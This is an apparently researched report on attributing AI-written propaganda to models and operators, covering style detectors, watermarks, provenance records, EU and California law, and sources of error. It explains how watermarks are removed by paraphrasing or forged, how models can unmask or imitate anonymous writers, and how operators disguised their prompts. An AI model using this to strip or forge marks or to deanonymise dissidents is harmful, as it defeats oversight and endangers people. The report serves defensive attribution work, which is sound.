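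A detector might also answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise the real author and guesses a famous name. Desai and colleagues checked the detectors' explanations for signs of this. For most of the open-weight models' texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, the explanations cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests guessing. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the same dry wit in these two models' texts as in Claude's, and Opus 5.5 also noted endings that returned to the opening. Opus 5.5 also attributed 88% of texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but it found far fewer of Claude's traits in them.

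A separate stylometric analysis by the researchers showed the same shifts in style, even after they removed the dense way of writing that recent models from many labs share.

Fable 5.2 named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, 77% of texts by K2.6 and none by K3. Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026 and K3 came out in July, so unfamiliarity with K3 could explain why it stopped naming Moonshot. The second check matters because it found that K3's own writing had moved closer to Claude's, which unfamiliarity can't explain.

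To test the effect of distillation, Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it text from six models that other developers had distilled, each from one of those three. ATLAS matched all six to the right teacher, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to it. It matched two of the six to GPT even though one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

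ATLAS also attributed 85.2% of texts by Kimi K2.6 to Claude, but its only options were Claude, GPT and Gemini. This is consistent with Fable 5.2 naming Moonshot for most texts by the same model, because Kimi K2.6 could resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a style of its own.

Text sold as Kimi's may also sound like Claude because Claude wrote it, as happened when Moonshot secretly forwarded customer requests to Claude. Researchers can rule this out for an open-weight model by downloading it and generating the text themselves.

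A text in Claude's style could come from an Anthropic account or from a copy of Kimi K3 on a private server. Anthropic could find the text in its logs only if it came from an Anthropic account.

### Short posts

The texts in the lab-naming experiment were long, with a median of about 2,000 words for stories, 1,000 for op-eds and 870 for news. Those in the main ATLAS tests had 90 to 220 words, while a comment on X about a wind farm might have 30.

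Opus 5.5 named the right big lab about 98% of the time, regardless of text length. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy rose from 94.7% for texts of 500 to 999 words to about 99% for longer ones. Fable 5.2 made only two mistakes on the big three labs, on texts of 521 and 525 words. These results don't show how accurate the models would be on a 30-word post, which may contain no dashes or aphorisms.

Research on human authors suggests that accuracy could fall steeply when texts are short. *AuthBench* (2026) measures how well a system can find other texts by the same author. One system's score rose from 0.135 for short documents to 0.543 for the longest ones. AI models' writing may be more consistent than people's, so these figures can't be applied to it directly.

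Campaigns publish many posts, though, and investigators can pool them. Suppose a classifier choosing between two models picks the correct one for 60% of individual posts. If one model wrote 51 posts and the errors were independent, the majority verdict would be correct about 93% of the time. In practice, the gain would be smaller because the errors wouldn't be independent, since one prompt may have produced all the posts.

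*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. Its test, Anubis, uses the probability that a model assigns to a set of samples to judge whether most of them came from that model. This suits open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can calculate. But the researchers tried it on two models that specialise in writing code, which is very different from political comments.

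### Personas

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, studied text closer to a real campaign's. He gave four small models eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right commenter, and had them respond to 180 Reddit discussions with replies of about 300 characters. He found that the persona explained the replies' behaviour better than the model did.

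That is a reason to doubt that the profiles in the table would persist under a strong persona. But Olejnik measured political stance and tone, and a classifier may detect wording habits that a persona doesn't change. ATLAS's 98.0% score with persona prompts suggests that some habits do persist, at least in longer texts and with personas that don't have to argue about politics.

Olejnik also suggests that the personas' consistency could expose them. People vary their tone from one conversation to the next, so an account that never does may be automated. This would help show that a model runs the account, but not which model.

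### Edited and translated text

If an operator has one model write an article and another rewrite it, the wording comes mostly from the second model. A detector that correctly identifies the second model could still lead investigators to the wrong provider for the original article.

The experiments on identifying models mostly used unedited text. ATLAS's accuracy ranged from 99.7% down to 41.9% across four variations of an older benchmark, even though the subject matter was familiar, which suggests that changes to the text could matter.

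Desai and colleagues also asked the detectors to identify human authors, for whom the figures are clearer. After Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased texts to disguise the writer's style, Opus 5.5's success rate in naming the author fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to about 15% on a set of private peer reviews. Paraphrasing could well hide a model more thoroughly than a person, because what people write about often helps to identify them, while an operator can ask any model to write about anything.

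Translation also separates wording from content. When ChatGPT translated Russian articles about Konstantin Rudnev into Argentinian Spanish, it supplied the Spanish wording, but the arguments and their order came from the originals. A detector would have to rely on ChatGPT's habits in Spanish.

Those habits can differ a good deal from a model's habits in English. La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages, written by people and by seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They graded the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of a source's texts and is usually right when it names that source. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would have scored 0.125.

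| Language of the training texts | Best F1 score across all 18 languages |
|---|---|
| All 18 languages | 0.93 |
| English, Spanish and Russian | 0.72 |
| Russian only | 0.68 |
| Spanish only | 0.56 |
| English only | 0.43 |

A classifier trained on English text would probably perform poorly on a campaign in Arabic. Training it on examples in the campaign's language solves much of the problem, and most current models can generate those examples.

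It is less clear which other languages help when those examples are missing. La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian works well because its many word endings give a classifier more information about how a model writes. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2025), which also used the MULTITuDE collection of news articles, found nearly the opposite. Its classifiers transferred well from English and Spanish, but poorly from Russian and Ukrainian, except between those two and to Czech.

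Attribution is still difficult with longer texts. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) contains 928 books written by five recent models in six languages. Some classifiers' scores fell almost to zero when the test language differed from the training language, even when they had a whole book to analyze.

### Naming the human author

The same detectors can identify individual writers with a small change to the prompt. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments.

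Success depended on how much the person had written online. Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time for Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of the time for those with none. When it gave its answer a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

This could help investigators identify an operator, particularly one with a long public record, such as John Mark Dougan. An unknown employee of a marketing firm would be much harder to identify, as would anyone who has a model do the writing. For public peer reviews that Pangram judged to be AI-generated, the detectors identified the human author only 1% to 4% of the time.

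The same prompt works just as well on the people these operations target. The Chinese "cyber special operations" published personal information about dissidents, and a team like that could run an anonymous critic's posts through the prompt to try to identify the author. Desai and colleagues warn that whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse are at risk. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

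A model that can recognize someone's writing style can also imitate it. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the users whose style it recognized best, it attributed at least one of its two imitations to the real person. An operator could use such imitations to make a post look like someone else's work.

Providers could make their models refuse to identify people, but they rarely do now. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for only 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Anthropic's API, while it gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

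## Can watermarks and provenance records identify the model?

Distillation can give one lab's model the style of another's. A watermark could help identify the model in some cases where style isn't enough. Providers add watermarks on purpose, and detecting one normally requires a secret key. Kimi K3 often sounds like Claude, but it came out in July 2026, before Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text, so it can't have learned the watermark from Claude's output. If an article in Claude's style also carries Claude's watermark, it very probably passed through Claude.

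Images and other files can also carry a provenance record, which is a signed note of the tool that made or edited them.

### How a green list works

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It leaves the model itself alone and changes how the software draws each token:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
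2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green share is γ (gamma), for example one half.
3. The software adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the score of every green token. This multiplies the token's probability by e^δ, after which the software rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. The software draws a token as usual.

For example, a model continuing "The wind farm will ruin our" might give "view" a 50% chance, "coast" 30% and "town" 20%. If only "coast" is green and δ is 1, its chance rises to about 54%. Readers would not notice, since "coast" was already a reasonable word. The red and green lists change with the preceding token, so the same word may be red in the next sentence.

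The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected. The denominator is the standard deviation, or roughly how far the count would vary by chance in unmarked text. Unmarked text scores above 4 about three times in 100,000.

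The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". If the model gives that word a 99% chance and the word is red, a bonus of 1 for every alternative lowers the chance only to about 97%. A text full of names, figures and set phrases therefore carries less of the watermark than a rambling opinion piece.

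### One post and forty posts

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that the bonus is large enough to make 65% of the tokens in marked text green.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | z | Unmarked text that scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short post | 25 | 16.25 on average | 1.5 | About 1 in 15 |
| One long comment | 200 | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Forty short posts together | 1,000 | 650 | 9.5 | Less than 1 in 10²⁰ |

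For the long comment, the surplus is 130 − 100 = 30 and the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so the score is 4.2. The score rises with length because the surplus grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Forty times as much text gives a score about 6.3 times as high.

So one comment about the wind farm would prove nothing, but forty together could show that a marked model wrote much of the batch. Even if only twenty of the forty carried the mark, the green share would be 57.5% and z would still be about 4.7.

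Investigators have to choose the posts for reasons unconnected with the mark, such as the accounts' ages or the times at which they post. Picking the forty posts with the highest share of green words from a million unmarked ones would produce a high score. A word always gets the same colour when it follows the same words, so a slogan repeated in all forty posts counts as only one piece of evidence.

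Scanning a whole platform needs a much stricter threshold. Among ten million unmarked posts, a threshold of 4 would flag about 300, and the 1% false-positive rate that OpenAI uses in its published tests would flag 100,000. Raising the threshold to 5.2 would cut the false alarms to about one, but a text with 65% green tokens would then need about 300 tokens to reach it, up from about 180. A 25-token post could never reach it, because its score would be only 5 even if every token were green. It makes more sense to group suspicious accounts by other evidence first and then test their posts together.

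### SynthID-Text and textGrain

The largest providers watermark text by running a knockout tournament between candidate tokens, rather than using a plain green list. Google DeepMind published this method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it. The software draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the rounds: the key and the preceding tokens determine a value for each candidate, the candidates are paired, and the one with the higher value in each pair advances.

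The values are usually 0 or 1, and a coin toss settles ties. In one round with two candidates, if only "coast" has a 1, it wins whenever at least one candidate is "coast". The chance of that is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. If "coast" has a 0 and the other words have a 1, it wins only when both candidates are "coast", a 9% chance. The average of 51% and 9% is 30%, the probability the model originally gave "coast".

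A green list lacks this balance, so it slightly changes the model's word choices overall. SynthID-Text also has a stronger mode that does the same.

The detector recalculates the values for each token and averages them. The average should be close to one half in unmarked text, and it is higher in marked text. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used 31 rounds in its experiments, with the four preceding tokens as context. A literal tournament of that size would need over two billion candidates for each token, so the software calculates the outcome directly. The paper also estimates how much of a text carries the mark, which matters for a mixed batch of posts.

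SynthID-Text's original design includes a detector trained on example texts. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, instead scores SynthID-Text with a z-test, whose false-positive rate can be calculated from a formula. It avoids the trained detector because that detector's results depend on the training examples, and because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. The watermark affected the quality of prose no more than changing the random seed did, but on code the detector did little better than guessing. A watermark would therefore have been little help in attributing the software that an Istanbul firm built with Claude for its fake X accounts.

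OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, which average out to the original ones. The key selects a version, and the software then makes a fresh random draw from it. This draw keeps answers to the same prompt varied, but it also weakens the link between the key and the text.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated when watermarks remain detectable after someone edits the text. Suppose a text has n tokens, the watermark survives in a share n^−p of them, and the model's uncertainty about each token is proportional to n^−q. As n grows, the best detector can find two older kinds of watermark if 2p + q is less than 1. For textGrain in its basic form, p + q has to be less than one half. If p and q are both 0.3, for example, the detector can find only the older watermarks.

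This result applies to very long texts and gives no error rate for an ordinary article. The comparison with older schemes also leaves out SynthID-Text. OpenAI says that in its own tests textGrain did as well as SynthID-Text or better, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, notes that OpenAI's announcement gave no figures for this.

### What a key can identify

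A detector can recognise only watermarks made with the keys it has. If a company uses one key for all its models, a match points to the company. A separate key for each model would identify the model. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a separate key for each customer would identify the account without adding anything to the text.

A single watermark can also carry a number, such as an account ID. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts SynthID-Text to hold 16, 32 or 64 bits, and 32 bits would be enough to give more than four billion accounts their own ID. Researchers have worked on watermarks that identify individual users since at least *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024).

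Testing more keys raises the chance of a false match. A provider that tested one text against a million customers' keys at a threshold of 4 would expect about 30 innocent customers to match. To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, it would need a threshold of about 5.6, which would take about 350 tokens of text if 65% of them were green. If the customer was a reseller, a correct match would identify only the reseller.

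Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it uses such keys. Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text, and that neither the mark nor the key contains information about the user. OpenAI likewise says its signals contain no details of the user, organisation or prompt. By these descriptions, a text watermark identifies the lab but not the exact model or the user's account. Nemecek and colleagues found no way for an outsider to confirm how a company assigns its keys, so the public has to rely on what the companies say.

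A provider investigating its own customers has less need for account-level marks because it can search its logs for the text. Marks are more useful to people without logs. They could also show that a service advertising another model was passing requests to Claude, as Moonshot did.

### Images, audio and video

Google also makes versions of SynthID for images, audio and video. These change the content itself, for instance by altering an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to see. OpenAI has licensed or adopted the technology for its own images and audio, so a SynthID watermark alone does not show that a Google model made the content.

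Provenance records mostly follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a tool makes an image, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It puts the hash into a record with the tool's name and what the tool did, and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against the company's public certificate and recalculate the hash. If someone changed the picture without adding a new record, the hashes will not match.

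A provenance record can give more detail than a watermark, including when a tool made or edited the file, but it is much easier to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and a platform may strip the record when someone uploads the original. An invisible watermark is embedded in the image itself, so it may survive a screenshot, light cropping or the compression that follows an upload. OpenAI warns that heavy cropping or compression can still make the watermark undetectable, and that very short audio clips are hard to check.

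The "No Bell" banner was apparently a Gemini picture that ChatGPT had altered. If the operator made it today and kept the original file, a provenance record might list the ChatGPT edit. Investigators working from the copy uploaded to Facebook might have only the watermarks.

Marks also depend on the maker of the tool. The companies behind face-swapping programs for scammers have no commercial reason to add one.

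### Who marks what in December 2026

| Provider | Text | Images, audio and files | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text on 19 Claude models, worldwide | C2PA records on supported files, such as PNG and JPEG | Files: anyone. Text: approved organisations |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products | SynthID on most AI images, audio and video | Text: no public tool as of September 2026 |
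| OpenAI | textGrain for ChatGPT users in the EU; optional for API customers | C2PA and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio, C2PA on PDFs | Images, audio and PDFs: anyone. Text: approved researchers |

The entries for Google come from Nemecek and colleagues and from Information Age. OpenAI has no entry for video because it has discontinued Sora, its video generator.

The difference in text coverage matters for campaigns because operators in Russia, China and Cambodia ran most of the OpenAI cases described so far, and ChatGPT would not mark their text unless it treated them as users in the EU. In the API, the mark has to be switched on, which a propagandist has no reason to do. Claude's mark applies in every country and on partners' cloud services. The one weakness listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* is that six older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer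 changes settings such as the temperature.

OpenAI limits its text detector to institutions that study watermarks and how people understand them, so a newsroom investigating a suspicious article may not qualify. Anthropic's list of eligible groups is broader and includes regulators, police, media and fact-checkers. For images and audio, OpenAI offers higher usage limits to newsrooms and fact-checkers, but not for commercial fraud prevention. A bank could still check a few suspicious images with the public tool.

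OpenAI and Anthropic used account records and output matching to attribute cases such as "Fish Food" and LKM's fake news sites, and their published evidence does not include a watermark. Timing explains much of this, since OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026 and Anthropic's nine influence cases cover activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, mostly before Claude's text carried a watermark.

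### Removing and forging marks

Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, at a false-positive rate of 1%, found the textGrain watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. Detection also varied across the EU's 24 official languages. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark, it detected 69% of Spanish texts but only 42% of Romanian ones.

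Changing a quarter of the words weakens the watermark so much partly because each token's evidence depends on the tokens before it. If a scheme uses the four preceding tokens, as SynthID-Text did in the experiments above, a token provides evidence only if it and those four are all unchanged. With random changes, that is true of 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of positions. In the green-list example, the green share would fall from 65% to about 53.6%. A single article would then look unmarked, but about 3,200 tokens, or around 130 short posts, would still give a score of 4. Many campaigns produce well over that.

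Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that paraphrasing and translation greatly weaken marks like SynthID-Text, while light editing mostly does not. Raschka notes that rewording the text with a model that doesn't add a watermark would remove the mark, though the text might get worse. Campaigns that already pass articles through several models could remove a mark without meaning to. After Anthropic announced its watermark, a tool advertised as removing it gained over 10,000 stars within a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

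Image watermarks are vulnerable as well. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested a general removal method, UnMarker, on several of them. UnMarker cut the best detection rate to 43% for watermarks that change an image's structure, which are harder to remove.

A forged watermark is a more serious problem for attribution than a missing one, because it can lead investigators to blame the wrong company rather than leave the source unknown. An attacker who collects enough marked text can learn part of the pattern and imitate it without the key. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich did this to several green-list schemes for less than $50, with an average success rate of over 80%. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) continues this line of research, and a study for the European Commission (2026) includes how hard a watermark is to learn and forge in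 its assessment of reliability.

A genuine watermark can still mislead. When Claude translates a human writer's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries the full mark. An operator could use the mark on a dissident's translated testimony to claim that AI invented the testimony. Someone could also reverse the meaning of a marked text by changing a few words, and the mark would probably survive. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes combining watermarks so that a detector can identify both the source and such changes.

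C2PA records are harder to forge, because a false record needs a signature from a key that checkers trust. But a signer with a trusted key can still sign a false record. Nikon revoked its camera certificates in September 2025 after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken.

### Why open-weight models are different

Text watermarks normally come from the software that picks each token, not from the model's weights. An operator who self-hosts a model runs that software and can leave the watermark out. CopyCop's articles would carry a watermark only if its operators had chosen to add one.

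The SynthID-Text watermark is an optional setting in Hugging Face's software for running open-weight models. Even if an operator used it, the watermark might not identify the model. Models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can share a watermark and a detector, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

Researchers have tried to build a watermark into a model's weights so that it appears whatever software the operator uses. In 2024, Chenchen Gu and colleagues trained models on watermarked text until the models produced the watermark on their own, but further training on ordinary text removed it. This is a serious weakness because operators may fine-tune their models. Dougan, for one, talked about fine-tuning models on TASS articles.

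Another approach is to make small, secret changes to the model's weights. Miranda Christ and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a mark can resist removal, under certain assumptions about what the attacker knows. In 2025, Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested existing marks for open-weight models against common changes such as fine-tuning and merging, and found that none was durable. Even a durable mark would not help identify the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

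### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

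The Act requires the mark to show that AI was involved, which is only the first thing an investigator would want to know. The mark does not have to identify the model or the customer.

About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out the duty. The Code does not require watermarks in code snippets or in text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed this limit with major providers, and that a drafting chair said quality suffers only in very short texts. The limit would exempt a single fake comment, but a batch of fifty written in one response would be long enough to need a watermark.

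According to the law firm Bristows, the Code also requires signatories to offer a free detector, with an exception for small providers whose detectors are expensive to run. The detector has to be accessible to "the relevant audience", and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far interpreted that phrase narrowly for text. There is no common detector, so anyone checking a file currently has to try each company's system in turn, as IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out.

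California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. Where technically feasible, they must embed a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Unlike the EU's rule, this would identify the exact model that made a picture. Providers must also offer a free public detection tool that does not reveal personal information about the user.

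The California law was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but an amendment in October 2025 moved the date to 2 August 2026. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to show users any standard provenance data they find in a file, and bars them from knowingly stripping it out. From the same date, sites that offer generative systems for download may not knowingly host ones that leave out the hidden disclosure.

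## How reliable is an attribution, and how does it fail?

Different kinds of evidence support different levels of attribution and tend to fail in different ways. A watermark may reveal only which company's AI produced a text, while the provider's logs can link it to one customer's account.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Typical error | Can an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account telemetry with output matching | The exact model and the account; sometimes the operator | Mistaking the account's owner for the operator, or one provider's part for the whole campaign | No; outsiders can read the posts but not the logs |
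| Leaked instructions | That a model wrote the text, and what the operator wanted | Treating the model's summary of its instructions as their exact wording | Yes, if someone has saved the page |
| Style | AI or human; often the lab, if it is one of the largest; rarely the exact model | Naming the lab whose style another model has picked up | Yes, while the same detector remains available |
| Watermark | The lab; the model or account only if each has its own key | Missing a mark that rewriting has removed, or accepting a forged one | Only with access to the provider's detector |
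| Provenance record | The tool that made or edited a file, and often when | Finding nothing because a platform stripped the record | Yes, with the original file |

None of these normally identifies a sponsor. Operators sometimes name a client in their prompts, but investigators then need payment records or outside sources to check the claim.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence favours one explanation over a rival:

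likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence under explanation A ÷ probability of the same evidence under explanation B

Suppose an investigator has narrowed the source of an article to Claude or Kimi K3, and a style detector labels it "Claude". The best detectors give that label to nearly all Claude texts, say 99%, but also to about 89% of Kimi K3 texts. The label is therefore 99 ÷ 89, or about 1.1, times as likely if Claude wrote the article as if Kimi K3 did. A ratio of 1 would make the label useless for choosing between the two models, so a ratio of 1.1 hardly helps.

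The investigator's conclusion should also depend on the prior odds, the odds before the detector gave its answer. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, here 1.1, gives the new odds. If Claude and Kimi K3 seemed equally likely, the odds of Claude go from 1 to 1.1, and its probability rises from 50% to about 52%. If the operator is known to run models on a private server, Kimi K3 might have seemed nine times as likely as Claude. The new odds are then 1/9 × 1.1, or about 0.12, so the probability of Claude is only about 11%, even though the detector's answer was Claude.

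| Probability of A before the evidence | After evidence with a ratio of 1.1 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% | 11% | 92% |
| 50% | 52% | 99% |
| 90% | 91% | 99.9% |

The same detector is far more useful if the alternative is a GPT model, because the best detectors almost never confuse the two. The likelihood ratio is then probably 100 or more. Even that isn't enough when the prior probability is tiny, as it is when someone tests every post on a platform.

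Using more detectors wouldn't solve the Kimi K3 problem. The three best detectors all make the same mistake, and even if their errors were independent, three ratios of 1.1 would multiply to only about 1.3.

Output matching can produce much larger likelihood ratios. In "Fish Food", six tweets from one batch appeared on six X accounts, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the ratio is that large only when the alternative explanation is coincidence. The match is equally probable whether the user controlled the accounts or sold the tweets to whoever did, so the ratio between those two explanations is about 1.

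Investigators rarely have measured percentages like the detector's, but they can still ask how often they would see the same evidence if their conclusion were wrong. In "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America, the operators' reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire at the sham research centre. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI inferred from this that the operators likely controlled the centre rather than just working there or observing it. That seems reasonable because ordinary employees seldom decide their colleagues' pay.

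The evidence is weaker for a link to Politology, the reported successor to Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations. The operators asked ChatGPT about it "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. People who worked for Politology might do that, but so might a competitor or a contractor looking for business.

### Several models in one workflow

An attribution can be correct for one step of the work and wrong for the whole campaign. OpenAI described an example in October 2025. "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, had returned after OpenAI first disrupted it in 2024. Its operators used ChatGPT to write Russian scripts for short videos about Africa. In the most elaborate cases, they split a script into two-sentence pieces, had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each, and then had it translate the whole script into French.

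Another company's model apparently made the videos, but OpenAI could not tell which. One French caption contained a grammatical error, "ces" for "ses", that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so OpenAI inferred that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had proofread it. An investigator might therefore find one company's watermark in the pictures, another company's style in the script, and a caption error that came from neither company's model.

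Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators in OpenAI's cases at the time typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan. OpenAI would see the intentions but not the finished material, and the other provider might see only harmless-looking requests for pictures.

Operators also change models over time. Axios suggested that one actor was using both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools, because OpenAI's "A2Z" case overlapped with a later Anthropic case. But OpenAI had disrupted "A2Z" the year before, so the actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT. In another case, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a campaign of Chinese origin that it called "Nine—emdash Line", but the Philippine news site Philstar found part of the network still active on X afterward. Attributing the later posts to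 ChatGPT because of the earlier ones could easily be wrong.

### Copied text and innocent people

A detector can correctly identify an author without helping to find the operator. Russian operators promoted a supposed community of experts called the International Burke Institute, which had copied most of the articles OpenAI checked. One article carried the name of a professor at the University of Nottingham, but OpenAI traced it to Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford. A detector that names human authors might have correctly recognised Samad's writing, but that would have led investigators to a victim of the operation.

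The institute's list of experts was also an unreliable guide to who was involved. It included at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

OpenAI corrected a similar mistake in its assessment of the "Stop News" operation. In 2024, it placed the operation in Category 3 of the six-level Breakout Scale, largely because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2.

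A stolen AI account can make its owner look guilty in the same way. A sudden change in language, working hours or location could reveal the theft. These changes are harder to spot on an account that a reseller shares among many customers and whose use varies anyway.

Investigators can also mistake an honest customer's prompts for abuse. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it examines falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

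Output matching can correctly link an account to an operation even when the account's owner doesn't know about the deception. The researchers whom "Dark Clark" recruited in Latin America apparently worked in good faith. If one of them had polished a paper with a personal ChatGPT account, output matching would have tied that account to a Russian operation.

### False blame

Operators already forge evidence against people they want to discredit. For example, "Dark Clark" produced fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. Operators could similarly forge evidence against an AI company or its customers.

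The simplest way for an operator to blame another company would be to have Claude rewrite another model's article, which would give the article a genuine Claude watermark. An operator could also forge a watermark, or use Kimi K3 and let its resemblance to Claude mislead investigators. None of the campaigns discussed so far is known to have used these methods to blame another company, but a successful attempt would be hard to recognise.

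The blamed provider could search its logs for the text, and a match would show which account had produced or processed it. If there was no match, the mark might be forged, but someone could also have edited the text heavily, or the provider might no longer have the records. Outsiders would have to take the word of a provider that has an interest in clearing its name.

### When operators write the evidence

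Providers learn a lot from the reports that operators write for their superiors, but operators have a reason to exaggerate in them. NPR reported that the "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had not caused.

Some internal reports are accurate, however. The people behind "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation, used ChatGPT to write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that OpenAI found the network's social media behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review. Operators probably have less to gain from inventing procedures than from inventing results, and outsiders can often check whether accounts followed a procedure.

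The user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. This supports the claim fairly well, because five unrelated people would be unlikely to impersonate the same man on the same day.

The user also claimed that thousands of abusive complaints had led X to restrict Hui's real account. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, the account was restricted. This is weaker support, because the user could have noticed the restriction and taken credit for it. OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone had sent the complaints.

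Users' claims about their own operations are more credible when they are unflattering. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments. Someone trying to impress a superior would have little reason to invent such a poor result, although the number of posts could still be inflated.

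### Attempts at disguise

Many people treat the em-dash as a sign of AI writing, and operators have noticed. Scammers who were likely in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave it out. The "No Bell" user sometimes did the same and also asked for the style of a human journalist. At least one published article from each of "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone" lacked em-dashes that ChatGPT had written. The "Trolling Stone" article was otherwise almost identical to ChatGPT's version.

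Removing the dashes might fool a reader who relies on them, but it does little to prevent output matching, because the provider has the original text. If an operator deletes six dashes from a 3,000-character article, the similarity score that researchers used on CopyCop's articles would be 1 − 6/3,000, or 0.998. Rewriting the article with another model would disguise it much better. The provider might then have to rely on the order of the arguments, unusual names and the time of publication.

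An attempt at disguise can leave evidence in the logs. A request for fewer dashes is not very suspicious, because plenty of honest writers make it. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian, which far fewer honest users would have a reason to do.

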